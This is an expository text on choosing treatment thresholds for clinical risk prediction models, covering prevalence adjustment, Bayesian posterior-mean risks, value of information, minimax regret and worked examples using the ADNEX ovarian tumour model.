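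### When the adjustment is wrong

All of this assumes that the distribution of scores has not changed among people with the event or among people without it. That would be true if the disease became rarer but looked the same in those who had it, but it is often false when a test moves from one kind of clinic to another. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity, whereas neither would change with prevalence if the assumption held.

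Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found lower specificity at higher prevalence but no systematic effect on sensitivity. They suggest that the mix of patients affects both the prevalence and the test's accuracy. For example, people without the disease who see a specialist have often been referred because their symptoms resemble it, so they are more likely to test positive than people without the disease in general practice. They advise clinicians to look for studies with a prevalence close to their own, which is sensible even for someone who plans to adjust the predictions.

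The adjustment itself can also cause the error. Suppose the general hospital has less cancer only because its patients are younger, the model already includes age, and the risk at each age is the same in both places. The woman's 20% is then correct, and reducing it to 4% would count the effect of age twice and deny her an operation she should have. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) calls this covariate shift, as opposed to the prior probability shift that the formula corrects. Both shifts can produce the same prevalence, so a hospital that knows only its own prevalence can't tell whether to adjust. It needs some patients with known outcomes, or at least a good idea of why its patients are different.

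### The posterior mean

A model's predicted risks are uncertain even in the population it came from, because a different sample of patients would have produced slightly different coefficients. Analysts usually ignore this uncertainty and report a plug-in prediction, computed from the single best estimate of the coefficients. A Bayesian analysis combines a prior over the coefficients with the data to get a posterior distribution, which implies a distribution for each person's risk.

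If the risk were known to be *p*, acting would gain (*H* + *B*)(*p* − *t*). When *p* is uncertain, the expected gain is the average of this over the posterior distribution. Since *H*, *B* and *t* are constants, the average is

(*H* + *B*)(E[*p*] − *t*),

where E[*p*] is the posterior mean risk. One should therefore act when the posterior mean is at least *t*. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, set out this argument and note that versions of it go back several decades. It works because the gain is a straight-line function of the risk. An overestimate and an equally large underestimate then change the gain by equal and opposite amounts.

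The posterior mean usually differs from the plug-in prediction. Most medical models are logistic regressions, which add up a person's risk factors on the log-odds scale and convert the total to a probability. Suppose the posterior distribution of someone's log-odds is normal, with mean −2.5 and standard deviation 1. The plug-in risk is 1/(1 + e^2.5), or 7.6%. The risk would be 18.2% at one standard deviation above the mean and 2.9% at one below. The upward change is more than twice as large as the downward one, so the posterior mean risk is higher than 7.6%. Numerical integration gives 10.5%.

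With a 10% threshold, the plug-in prediction for this person is too low to justify acting, but the posterior mean is high enough. Acting is the right choice for someone who accepts the distribution, even though there is a 62% chance that the true risk is below 10%. When the risk is above 10%, it is often far above it, so the expected benefit of acting in those cases outweighs the expected harm in the others.

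The next table keeps the centre at −2.5 and changes only the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the log-odds | Plug-in risk | 95% interval for the risk | Posterior mean | Act at a 10% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% | none | 7.6% | no |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 3.0% to 17.9% | 8.3% | no |
| 1 | 7.6% | 1.1% to 36.8% | 10.5% | yes |
| 1.5 | 7.6% | 0.4% to 60.8% | 13.8% | yes |

For plug-in risks above 50%, averaging instead lowers the prediction. Averaging is a useful correction because models fitted to small samples tend to be overconfident, predicting risks that are too low for people at low risk and too high for people at high risk.

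A doctor can get a good approximation without integration. Sadatsafavi and Riley recommend a formula by the physicist David MacKay, which divides the central log-odds by √(1 + πσ²/8) before converting to a probability, where σ is the standard deviation of the log-odds and π is the usual constant. For the example above, it gives 10.7%. Calculating σ for a new patient requires knowing how uncertain the model's coefficients are and how their errors are correlated, but most published models come with only the coefficients.

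A standard deviation of 1 is large, so the difference is usually smaller than in this example. Sadatsafavi and Riley fitted a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack to only 500 patients, 27 of whom died, and used it to predict the risk for an imaginary patient, Sam, who is 61 and has a fast pulse and low blood pressure. With a flat prior, which treats all coefficient values as equally plausible beforehand, the plug-in risk is 3.2% and the posterior mean is 3.6%. With a prior that pulls the coefficients towards zero, the two figures are 4.4% and 4.8%. Both figures are below a 4% threshold with the first prior and above it with the second, so the choice of prior changes Sam's treatment but averaging does not. With two other priors, the plug-in risk is 3.6% and the posterior mean is 4.0%, so averaging does change the treatment.

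The proof guarantees the best result only on average over the posterior distribution, not for one particular population, whose true coefficients are fixed. In simulations, Sadatsafavi and Riley found that posterior means usually had a higher net benefit than plug-in predictions when samples were small, though not at every threshold.

### When the width of the interval matters

Once the posterior mean is known, the width of the interval around it doesn't matter for a one-off choice. Suppose one man's risk of high-grade cancer is equally likely to be 11% or 13%, and another's is equally likely to be 4% or 20%. Both have a mean risk of 12%. With the biopsy utilities used earlier, where *H* + *B* is 0.5, a biopsy has an expected gain of 0.01 for each man. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed the threshold would deny the second man a biopsy, even though his expected gain is the same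 as the first man's.

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, made the corresponding argument about paying for new medical treatments. A health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Insisting on significance favours current practice, and patients are worse off as a result. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about prediction models. It finds that the uncertainty about a single patient's risk is often uncomfortably large, even for models that perform very well in the population, but argues that a model's usefulness in the population is enough to justify basing decisions on it.

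The width does matter if the doctor can find out more before deciding. If the second man could learn his true risk, he would have the biopsy at 20%, gaining 0.05, and refuse it at 4%, gaining nothing. His expected gain would rise from 0.01 to 0.025, so the information is worth up to 0.015 to him. It is worth nothing to the first man, who should have the biopsy at either of his two possible risks.

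The same calculation can help researchers decide whether a model needs more data. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2021) defines the expected value of perfect information as the expected net benefit of using the correct model, minus that of the best policy available now, which might be to use the current model, treat everyone or treat no one. The correct model gives the true average risk for each combination of predictors, so researchers using it still wouldn't know which patients will die.

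To estimate this value, they draw new samples of patients from the original one, with replacement, and refit the model to each. They treat each refitted model as one possible version of the truth and average the results. In their main example, with 1,000 heart attack patients and a treatment threshold of 2%, the fitted model was expected to improve net benefit by 0.0006 and the correct model by 0.0011. The difference, 0.0005, is equivalent to one extra true positive per 2,000 patients. The gain per patient is small, but among 100,000 future patients it would be equivalent to 50 extra true positives, which might well justify a larger study. This difference is an upper limit on what a study could add, since no real study produces the correct model. Expected value of sample information calculations estimate the gain from a sample of a given size, and *Expected value of sample information calculations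 for risk prediction model development* (2024) applies them to new models.

*Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) applies the idea to a hospital that is testing an existing model on its own patients. The hospital is uncertain about the net benefits of using the model and of treating everyone. For each plausible pair of values, the method calculates how much better the best policy would be than the current choice, then averages these differences. If using the model is the best policy for every plausible pair, further testing has no value for this decision, even if the intervals around the net benefits are wide.

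The width can also matter to someone who simply dislikes not knowing the odds. Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one with an unknown bias, even if they have no reason to expect heads more than tails. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Whether it makes people reluctant to act depends on which option is more exposed to the uncertainty. Suppose a man's risk of high-grade cancer is equally likely to be 2% or 16%, so his mean risk is 9%. The expected utilities are as follows.

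| | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 16% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 0.947 | 0.926 | 0.9365 |
| No biopsy | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.9415 |

He should not have the biopsy if he decides by the posterior mean. But his utility varies much less if he has it, and an ambiguity-averse man might prefer it for that reason. Giving the worse possibility a weight of 57% instead of 50% would be enough to change his choice. This seems a matter of taste when a single patient is choosing for himself, but it would be harder for a doctor to defend as a policy for many such men with unrelated uncertainties, because the uncertainties would largely average out and the men would lose an average of 0.005 in utility each.

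### Uncertain utilities

The harm and benefit of acting may be as uncertain as the risk. If this uncertainty is unrelated to whether the person has the event, the solution is to calculate the threshold from the average *H* and the average *B*, as for the bank that couldn't see the size of a payment. Suppose *H* is 1 and *B* is equally likely to be 4 or 19. The average *B* is 11.5, so the right threshold is 1/12.5, or 8%. Averaging the two possible thresholds, 20% and 5%, would give 12.5%, which is too high. For someone with a risk of 10%, acting loses 0.5 if *B* is 4 and gains 1 if *B* is 19, an expected gain of 0.25, but a threshold of 12.5% would rule it out. As Elkan notes, the best policy is not a linear function of the costs.

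This is a problem when people know only the ratio of harm to benefit. A doctor who is unsure whether a true positive is worth 4 or 19 false positives could just as well set *B* to 1, in which case *H* is either 1/4 or 1/19. The average *H* is then 0.151, and the threshold rises from 8% to 13% even though the doctor's beliefs haven't changed. Boutilier (2003) studied this problem in software that makes decisions for users whose preferences are only partly known, and found that averaging over uncertain utilities gives results that depend on how one represents them.

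The doctor can choose between 8% and 13% by asking which quantity is uncertain. If the harm of an unneeded operation (*H*) is well established but the benefit to people with cancer (*B*) is uncertain, *H* should stay fixed, and 8% is right. If the benefit is well established but the risk of complications is uncertain, *B* should stay fixed, and 13% is right. If both are uncertain, the doctor needs to estimate them in common units, such as years of healthy life.

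Choosing a threshold is harder when the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The clinicians consulted about ovarian tumours gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Averaging the values of *H* and *B* implied by these two extremes alone gives a threshold of 9% if everyone's *H* is set to 1, and 26% if everyone's *B* is. The first method assumes that all the clinicians consider an unneeded operation equally bad, and the second that they all consider a properly treated cancer equally good. We can't tell from their stated thresholds which assumption is true. A guideline committee that simply averaged the two thresholds, to get 22.5%, would still not have answered that question.

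### Are priors arbitrary?

Critics of Bayesian methods object that the prior is a matter of opinion, so two people with the same data can reach different decisions. This objection is weak when the prior is a prevalence, because prevalence can be measured. It is more serious for priors on a model's coefficients, as Sam's case showed, or on a risk estimated from few patients.

Suppose a new clinic has treated 50 patients, of whom 4 had a complication. A doctor who starts with a flat prior, under which every risk from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, gets a posterior mean of 5/52, or 9.6%. A colleague whose prior is equivalent to having seen 20 patients with 4 complications gets 8/70, or 11.4%. With a 10% threshold, they would make different decisions. After 500 patients and 40 complications, their estimates would be 8.2% and 8.5%, both below the threshold. Disagreement about the prior therefore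 matters most when data are scarce, which is also when Bayesian averaging makes the most difference.

Kasy (2026), in *Statistical decision theory*, gives two general replies to the objection. One relies on a theorem, first proved by Abraham Wald, that under fairly mild conditions every admissible rule is the Bayes rule for some prior. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in at least one case. Suppose there are only two possible truths, and plot each rule's expected loss under one against its expected loss under the other. The admissible rules lie on the lower-left edge of the plot. Mixing rules at random fills in any dents in this edge, so one can draw a straight line that touches it at any admissible rule and has no rule below it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two truths, and these weights are the prior.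 The line that touches the ROC curve at the best cut-off works in the same way.

People who refuse to state a prior therefore still act as if they had one, provided that their rule is admissible. This answers the complaint that only Bayesians need priors, but it doesn't show that any particular prior is sensible. Admissibility is a very weak requirement. A doctor who never treats anybody, whatever the data, follows an admissible rule, since no other rule does as well if the true risk is close to zero.

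Kasy's other reply starts from conditions on how a person ranks decision rules. The person must be able to compare any two rules and prefer lower losses. Their preference between two rules must stay the same if each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. Anyone who meets these conditions ranks rules by their average loss under some prior. Kasy finds this reply less convincing because the mixing condition is debatable. An ambiguity-averse person may well violate it, since a mixture can hedge against the unknown risk in a way that neither rule does alone.

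Neither argument helps the two doctors at the new clinic choose between 9.6% and 11.4%. They would do better to examine what their priors imply. The flat prior treats a complication rate of 90% as no less plausible than one of 10%, which hardly any doctor believes. The colleague's prior is reasonable if the earlier patients were similar to the new ones. Priors for a model's coefficients can be checked in the same way. Sadatsafavi and Riley tested one that implies a 95% probability that a predictor multiplies the odds of death by a factor between 1/39 and 39. Most doctors could accept such a wide range for most predictors, and it still rules out the extreme values that small samples sometimes produce. Ordinary regression is equivalent to using a flat prior, so it is no more neutral than regression with this one.

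The doctors can also try several defensible priors. If all of them put the posterior mean on the same side of the threshold, the choice of prior doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the doctors can collect more data. If they have to decide now and can't settle on a prior, they can use a rule that doesn't need one, such as minimax regret.

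## Minimax regret: choosing a threshold without a prior

Suppose a doctor knows that a patient's risk of a disease is between 5% and 25% but has no prior over the values in that range. If the treatment threshold is 12%, treating is right if the true risk is 20% and wrong if it is 8%, so the threshold alone doesn't settle the decision.

Abraham Wald developed a general approach to such problems, which Manski (2019) explains in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. The decision maker lists every state of the world they consider possible, where each state is a value of the risk. A decision rule assigns an action to any data that might turn up, and the decision maker calculates its average performance in each state over all the samples that state could produce. Most rules do well in some states and badly in others. A Bayesian uses a prior to average over the states. Under minimax regret, which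 Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the decision maker instead chooses the rule whose largest expected regret in any state is smallest.

A wrong decision about someone with risk *p* loses *H* + *B* times the distance between *p* and *t*. If we choose units of utility that make *H* + *B* equal to 1, then

expected regret = |*p* − *t*| × probability of a wrong decision.

A rule that makes many errors at risks near the threshold may therefore have less regret than one that makes a few errors at risks far from it.

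### The midpoint rule

Suppose the doctor has no data, only a range from *L* to *U* that contains *t*. Treating does worst if the true risk is *L*, when its regret is *t* − *L*. Not treating does worst if the true risk is *U*, when its regret is *U* − *t*. Treating has the smaller maximum regret when *t* − *L* is less than *U* − *t*, which means

(*L* + *U*)/2 > *t*.

The doctor should therefore act as if the risk were at the midpoint of the range. If the range is 5% to 25% and the threshold is 12%, the largest possible regret is 0.07 for treating and 0.13 for not treating, so the doctor should treat.

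Manski (2018) derived this rule for cases where a risk model leaves out something the doctor knows. One example is a 40-year-old woman with a 9.0% lifetime risk of breast cancer according to an American risk calculator that doesn't account for alcohol use. In a national survey, 3.4% of women were heavy drinkers. If the same is true of women like her, the 9.0% is an average over a few heavy drinkers and many other women. The other women's risk must then be between 5.8% and 9.3%, but the heavy drinkers' risk could be anything from 0 to 100%, because there are too few of them to change the average much.

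Assumptions can narrow the range. If heavy drinking doesn't lower the risk, heavy drinkers have a risk of 9% to 100%, with a midpoint of 54.5%. If the other women's risk is also at least 8%, the range is 9% to 37%, with a midpoint of 23%. A doctor with a threshold of 30% would treat heavy drinkers under the first assumption alone, but not under both assumptions. The midpoint rule uses only the two ends of the range, so the doctor needs good reasons for both ends.

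Minimax regret is easily confused with maximin, which chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected utility. If illness is worse than health whether or not the doctor treats, the worst case for both actions is the highest possible risk, *U*, so maximin recommends treatment when *U* exceeds the threshold *t*. For a risk range of 5% to 15% and a threshold of 12%, maximin recommends treatment, but minimax regret does not.

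The states must also be risks, not outcomes. If the doctor considered only the two outcomes, illness and health, the largest regret would be *B* for not treating and *H* for treating. The doctor would then treat whenever *t* was below 50%, regardless of the evidence about the risk.

### Treating similar people differently

The midpoint rule assumes that everyone with the same range gets the same treatment. A health service could instead treat a randomly chosen fraction *f* of them. In the example above, its regret per person would be 0.07*f* if the true risk were 5% and 0.13(1 − *f*) if it were 25%. Maximum regret is lowest when these two values are equal, at *f* = 0.13/0.20, or 65%. It is then 0.046, compared with 0.07 for treating everyone.

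Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, compares splitting the group between treatment and no treatment to an investor's holding several assets. A Bayesian who adds up people's utilities would not split the group, because treating everyone is best whenever the mean risk is above *t*.

Many people object to splitting because similar patients deserve similar treatment. Manski replies that these patients all have the same chance of treatment beforehand, although he accepts that they end up treated differently. Splitting also creates a randomised experiment, so the health service can compare the two groups and adjust the fraction for later patients. This is a good reason for splitting, but a Bayesian could be persuaded by it too.

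### Using data

Data reduce the maximum regret. Suppose the doctor learns how many of 20 earlier patients of the same kind had the disease, and treats new patients if that number reaches some minimum. The range is still 5% to 25%, and the threshold is still 12%.

| Treat if at least | Largest expected regret from wrongly treating | Largest expected regret from wrongly not treating | Maximum regret |
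|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 were ill | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| 3 of 20 were ill | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 4 of 20 were ill | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

If the doctor treats only after seeing at least three cases, expected regret is highest when the true risk is about 19%. The doctor then has a 24% chance of seeing fewer than three cases and wrongly withholding treatment, so the expected regret is 0.07 × 0.24 = 0.017. This is the lowest maximum regret of the three rules, and about a quarter of the 0.07 without data. The rule is also the plug-in rule, because three cases in 20 (15%) is above the threshold and two (10%) is below it.

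*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) recommends evaluating machine-learning algorithms in this way, over all the samples and populations that might arise. Researchers usually test an algorithm on held-out data, which cannot show how it would have performed with a different training sample.

### Choosing the model and the threshold together

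In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, Manski (2021) studied the maximum regret of plug-in predictions. In a July 2026 draft, Dominitz and Manski extend this work to a population of different kinds of patients whose predictions all come from one model.

If the model is correctly specified (flexible enough to fit the true risks), its predictions approach those risks as the data grow. Comparing the predictions with *t* then leads to the right decision for everyone, so maximum regret falls to zero whatever *H* and *B* are. Researchers can therefore fit the model without knowing the utilities and leave doctors to choose the threshold.

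This separation fails when the model is misspecified. Suppose researchers study only men, and doctors use the same prediction for women, who make up 40% of patients. The threshold *t* is 10%, and nobody knows anything about women's risk. In the worst case, the men's risk is below 10%, so doctors treat nobody, but every woman has the disease. Regret is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 per patient. If doctors ignored the prediction for women and treated them all, the worst case would be that no woman had the disease, with a regret of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The best threshold for women is therefore so low that all their predictions exceed it, although *t* is still 10%. This conclusion depends on treating a 100% risk as a real possibility.

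Most misspecified models are harder to analyse, so Dominitz and Manski used a computer. Each patient in their test population has a covariate, such as symptom grade, with four equally common values. The true risk at each value can be any multiple of 5% from 0 to 100%, which gives 21⁴ = 194,481 possible states. They tried nine thresholds, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, separately for each covariate value, which gives 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations.

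The correct model estimates a separate risk for each value of the covariate. The four misspecified models are:

- the overall share of patients with the event, used as everyone's risk;
- a straight line fitted by least squares;
- a logistic curve fitted by least squares;
- a classifier that predicts only 0 or 1 and makes as few errors as possible.

They combined these models with four sets of utilities. In two sets, *t* was the same for everyone, at 50% or 80%. In the other two, it fell across the four values of the covariate, from 80% to 20% or from 90% to 10%. The next table gives the maximum regret with unlimited data for two of the sets.

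| Model | *t* = 50% for all, using *t* | *t* = 50% for all, best thresholds | *t* = 80, 60, 40, 20%, using *t* | *t* = 80, 60, 40, 20%, best thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Straight line | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Logistic curve | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0-or-1 classifier | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| No data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

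Changing the thresholds lowered the logistic curve's maximum regret by a third under the second set of utilities. Least squares makes predictions that are close to the true risks on average but can still fall on the wrong side of *t*. A different threshold can partly correct for this.

None of the misspecified models was best for every set of utilities. The classifier did best when *t* was 50%, but when *t* was 80% its maximum regret was 0.30, worse than the 0.20 from using no data. A correct model can also do worse than no data if doctors have to use one threshold for everybody. When *t* ranged from 10% to 90% across patients, the correct model had a maximum regret of 0.28 with the best common threshold, compared with 0.20 from ignoring the predictions and treating only the patients whose *t* was below 50%.

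Many of the 194,481 states are implausible. In some, the risk is 0% for mild symptoms, 100% for moderate ones and 0% again for severe ones, a pattern that neither a straight line nor a logistic curve can fit. Dominitz and Manski therefore repeated the computations with only the states in which the risk never falls as the covariate rises. With *t* kept at 50%, maximum regret dropped from 0.34 to 0.08 for the straight line and from 0.31 to 0.05 for the logistic curve. These restricted results are more relevant to a medical model whose predictors are known to raise the risk, and they suggest that ruling out implausible states can matter more than adjusting the threshold.

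Predicting the overall share for every patient still had a maximum regret of 0.25 when the threshold was 50% for everyone. Thresholds of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% reduced it to 0.08. The model gives everyone the same prediction, so it cannot distinguish patients with severe symptoms from those with mild ones. The unequal thresholds make this distinction because they let doctors treat severe cases at a much lower overall share.

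### Why small samples sometimes do better

Dominitz and Manski also simulated samples of 40 patients, ten for each value of the covariate. At a threshold of 50%, the correct model's maximum regret rose from 0 to 0.04, as expected with less data, but the straight-line model's maximum regret fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

They explain this with a case in which the model is correct but the threshold is wrong. Suppose the correct threshold *t* is 50%, doctors use 10%, and the true risk is 15%. With unlimited data, the prediction is 15% and doctors always treat, for a regret of 0.35. With data from ten patients, they treat only if at least two had the event, which happens 46% of the time, so the expected regret is 0.16. Sampling error sometimes moves the prediction to the correct side of the threshold, much as treating a random fraction of patients limits worst-case regret.

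A larger sample doesn't necessarily make decisions safer when the model or threshold is wrong. This isn't an argument for small samples, because doctors in this example could eliminate the regret by using the right threshold and collecting more data.

### Comparison with Bayesian averaging

Without data, minimax regret and Bayesian averaging agree if the prior mean and the midpoint are on the same side of *t*, which is always the case when the whole range is on one side. They also agree if the prior is symmetric around the midpoint, unless the midpoint is exactly *t*. But a Bayesian who thought risks near 5% were much more probable than risks near 25%, and whose prior mean was 9%, would not treat at a threshold of 12%.

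Minimax regret and Bayesian methods can disagree even when the prior is flat. If two of the 20 earlier patients were ill, a flat prior between 5% and 25% gives a posterior mean of 13%, so the Bayesian would treat. The minimax regret rule in the table above required three cases. Treating after two has lower average regret over the range but higher maximum regret.

Minimax regret can often be described as a Bayesian decision under the worst possible prior. For the health service that treated 65% of its patients, this prior gives a 35% probability to a risk of 25% and a 65% probability to a risk of 5%. Its mean is 12%, equal to the threshold *t*, so a Bayesian would be indifferent between treating and not treating. If *t* were 20%, the worst prior would have a mean of 20%. Minimax regret therefore doesn't require a stated prior, but the prior it implies depends on the utilities, which is odd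 if a prior is supposed to describe beliefs about the patients.

### Objections to worst-case reasoning

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" because it can ignore any amount of evidence. Manski replies that minimax regret does respond to evidence. In a trial with groups of equal size, it usually comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result, whereas maximin disregards the trial. But the economist Jörg Stoye showed that minimax regret can also ignore trial data when patients differ on a continuous characteristic and nothing limits how the treatment's effect varies with it.

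Minimax regret can let an improbable state determine the choice. Manski's example uses records of young offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of them, and 77% of those confined reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of those not confined. If one assumes nothing about how offenders would have behaved under the other sentence, confining everyone has a maximum regret of 0.45 and confining nobody has 0.55, so the minimax-regret choice is to confine everyone. The 0.55 comes from a state in which confinement would have stopped every unconfined offender from reoffending. Few people would think this likely, given that 77% of confined offenders reoffended. Such states can be excluded, but deciding which to exclude requires some of the same judgement as choosing a prior.

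Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. In the 5% to 25% example, treating had a maximum regret of 0.07 and not treating 0.13. Suppose a new drug becomes available that is better than no treatment by 0.08 if the risk is 5% and worse by 0.04 if it is 25%. The drug's maximum regret is 0.17, so the doctor won't choose it. But it raises the original treatment's regret at a risk of 5% to 0.15, which is more than the 0.13 for no treatment, so the doctor now prefers not to treat. Manski answers that such reversals don't lead anyone to choose an option that is worse than another in every state. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the availability of a drug the doctor rejects should be a reason to withhold a different treatment. The problem can't arise with only two fixed actions, as with a single threshold, but it could when doctors can also order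 another test.

James Berger, a Bayesian statistician, calls it "bizarre" to judge a decision by data one might have seen but didn't. Manski replies that anyone designing a study has to consider data they haven't yet seen, and that Berger's alternative requires a credible prior, which people often lack.

Someone who can narrow down the prior without settling on one can calculate the average regret of each action under every prior they find credible, then choose the action whose largest average regret is smallest. Suppose a doctor knows that the risk is either 5% or 25% and puts the probability of 25% somewhere between 10% and 40%. Treating has an average regret of at most 0.9 × 0.07 = 0.063, and not treating has one of at most 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.052. The doctor should therefore not treat, although the midpoint rule would recommend treatment.

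## The same patients under different thresholds

When researchers know every patient's final diagnosis, they can apply each threshold to the same patients and count the treatment errors. Wynants and colleagues did this for ADNEX, a risk model for ovarian tumours, using data in which 41% of the women had cancer. They derived one threshold from the medical consequences of each outcome and compared it with thresholds chosen without considering those consequences.

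### Four costs for an ovarian tumour

Wynants and colleagues set the cost of each outcome to their estimate of the percentage of women with that outcome who die or become severely ill.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 15 | 5 |
| Do not intervene | 95 | 0 |

The 95 reflects a late diagnosis and treatment by general surgeons or gynaecologists instead of cancer specialists. The 15 reflects the deaths that occur despite early detection and the harm done by surgery and chemotherapy. The 5 covers complications of unnecessary surgery. An untreated woman with a benign tumour has had only an ultrasound scan, which is very safe.

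*H* is therefore 5 and *B* is 95 − 15 = 80, so the benefit of properly treating one cancer equals the harm of 16 unneeded interventions. The threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

They examined other thresholds, including 31%, which gave the fewest errors in these data, and 41%, the prevalence of cancer. The next table applies their rounded sensitivities and specificities to 1,000 hypothetical women, 410 of whom have cancer.

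| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | Unneeded interventions | Deaths and severe illness | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 | 80 | 0.387 |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 12 | 177 | 80 | 0.387 |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 29 | 118 | 90 | 0.374 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 | 105 | 0.355 |
| 41% | 83% | 88% | 70 | 71 | 121 | 0.336 |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 98 | 59 | 143 | 0.308 |
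| None: treat everyone | 100% | 0% | 0 | 590 | 91 | 0.373 |

Raising the threshold from 6% to 31% reduces the number of errors from 238 to 138. But it also misses 41 more cancers, and given the harm assigned to each kind of error, 105 women die or become severely ill instead of 80. If doctors treated every tumour as malignant, the number would be 91. The threshold with the fewest errors is therefore worse than using no model, and so are thresholds set at the prevalence or at the common default of 50%.

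Rounding can't explain this result. Even if the sensitivity at 31% were 90%, the top of its confidence interval, the net benefit would be only 0.363. The net benefits at 6% and 10%, however, are too close to rank, and the net benefit at 20% is about the same as that of treating everyone.

The result is more sensitive to the assumed costs. Compared with treating everyone, the 31% threshold avoids about ten unneeded interventions for each cancer it misses. If an unneeded intervention cost 8 instead of 5, the 31% threshold would be slightly better than treating everyone, though still worse than the 6% or 10% threshold.

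### Why were errors fewest at 31%?

A calibrated model makes the fewest errors at a threshold of 50%, because above that level a woman is more likely than not to have cancer. A minimum at 31% suggests that ADNEX underestimated some risks, or that chance moved the minimum. Subtracting one row of the table above from another gives a rough check, because it shows how many women with and without cancer had predictions between the two thresholds.

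| Predicted risk | Women per 1,000 | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 368 | 2% |
| 6% to 10% | 57 | 7% |
| 10% to 20% | 75 | 22% |
| 20% to 31% | 50 | 41% |
| 31% to 41% | 38 | 54% |
| 41% to 50% | 41 | 71% |
| 50% or more | 371 | 84% |

Of the women with predictions between 31% and 50%, about 62% had cancer, so treating them reduced the number of errors. Chance could easily have moved the threshold with the fewest errors between 31% and 41%, where the totals differ by only three per 1,000 women, but it is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern. In *Clinical Utility of Risk Models to Refer Patients with Adnexal Masses*, Wynants, Timmerman and colleagues (2017) applied ADNEX to 2,403 women with the same prevalence. If these are the same data, about 190 women had predictions between 31% and 50%, and the sampling error on the 62% is about seven percentage points either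 way.

Underestimation therefore seems more likely, but this is an inference from rounded figures. The 2017 article, however, describes ADNEX as well calibrated in earlier validations. Both could be true if the errors were mostly in the middle of the scale, where few women have scores.

The 6% threshold depends only on how harmful each kind of error is, so underestimation doesn't change the true risk at which doctors should intervene. But if ADNEX also underestimated low risks, a woman with a prediction of 6% would have a true risk above 6%, and the best cut-off for ADNEX predictions would be lower than 6%. The 7% share among women with predictions of 6% to 10% gives no sign of this, but because of rounding alone, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 15%. The data support a low cut-off but don't show that it should be exactly 6%.

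### One cut-off for clinicians who disagree

In the later sample of 894 women, ADNEX clearly underestimated risk. Because clinicians' thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, Van Calster and colleagues drew a decision curve, which plots net benefit against the threshold. Each threshold sets both the cut-off and the weight on false positives. At every threshold in the clinicians' range, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than giving the advanced operation to everyone or to no one.

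This comparison assumes that each clinician applies their own threshold. If a hospital imposed a 10% cut-off on all of them, the net benefit, in true positives per 1,000 women, would be as follows.

| Clinician's own threshold | ADNEX, cut-off 10% | Recalibrated ADNEX, cut-off 10% | Advanced operation for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 453 | 462 | 458 |
| 10% | 443 | 444 | 428 |
| 40% | 341 | 277 | 142 |

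With the original predictions, the 10% cut-off misses 20 cancers and avoids 296 unneeded operations, or about 15 for each missed cancer. A clinician with a threshold of 5% considers a missed cancer as bad as 19 unneeded operations, and so would prefer to give everyone the advanced operation.

Recalibrating the model and keeping the 10% cut-off finds 13 more cancers and adds 105 unneeded operations, about eight per cancer. The change is barely worthwhile for a clinician whose threshold is 10% and clearly worthwhile for one whose threshold is 5%. At a threshold of 40%, where finding a cancer is worth only one and a half unneeded operations, the change is a large net loss. A clinician with that threshold should still want a recalibrated model, but with a 40% cut-off.

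Van Calster and colleagues found that, for a clinician with a threshold of 10%, recalibration moved the cut-off with the lowest expected loss from 6% to 15%. A cut-off of 6% before recalibration selects essentially the same women as 15% after it. With perfect calibration and unlimited data, the cut-off after recalibration would have been 10%. Chance probably explains much of the gap between 15% and 10%, although recalibration with a simple formula can also leave errors at particular risks.

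### ADNEX and an older index

Doctors have also used the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), which combines menopausal status, ultrasound findings and the blood marker CA-125. It gives a score, not a probability, and doctors often treat a score of 200 or more as high risk. The 2017 study compared it with ADNEX for deciding which women to refer to a specialist cancer centre.

At a threshold of 20%, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.348 and RMI 0.270. The difference is equivalent to 78 more correct referrals per 1,000 women, or 312 fewer unneeded ones. At thresholds below 20%, using RMI was worse than referring everyone. RMI's fixed cut-off of 200 selects the same women whatever the doctor's threshold is, so it can't suit both a doctor who would accept two unneeded referrals per cancer and one who would accept 19. The comparison is weaker because 40% of the women had no CA-125 measurement and the researchers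 estimated it.

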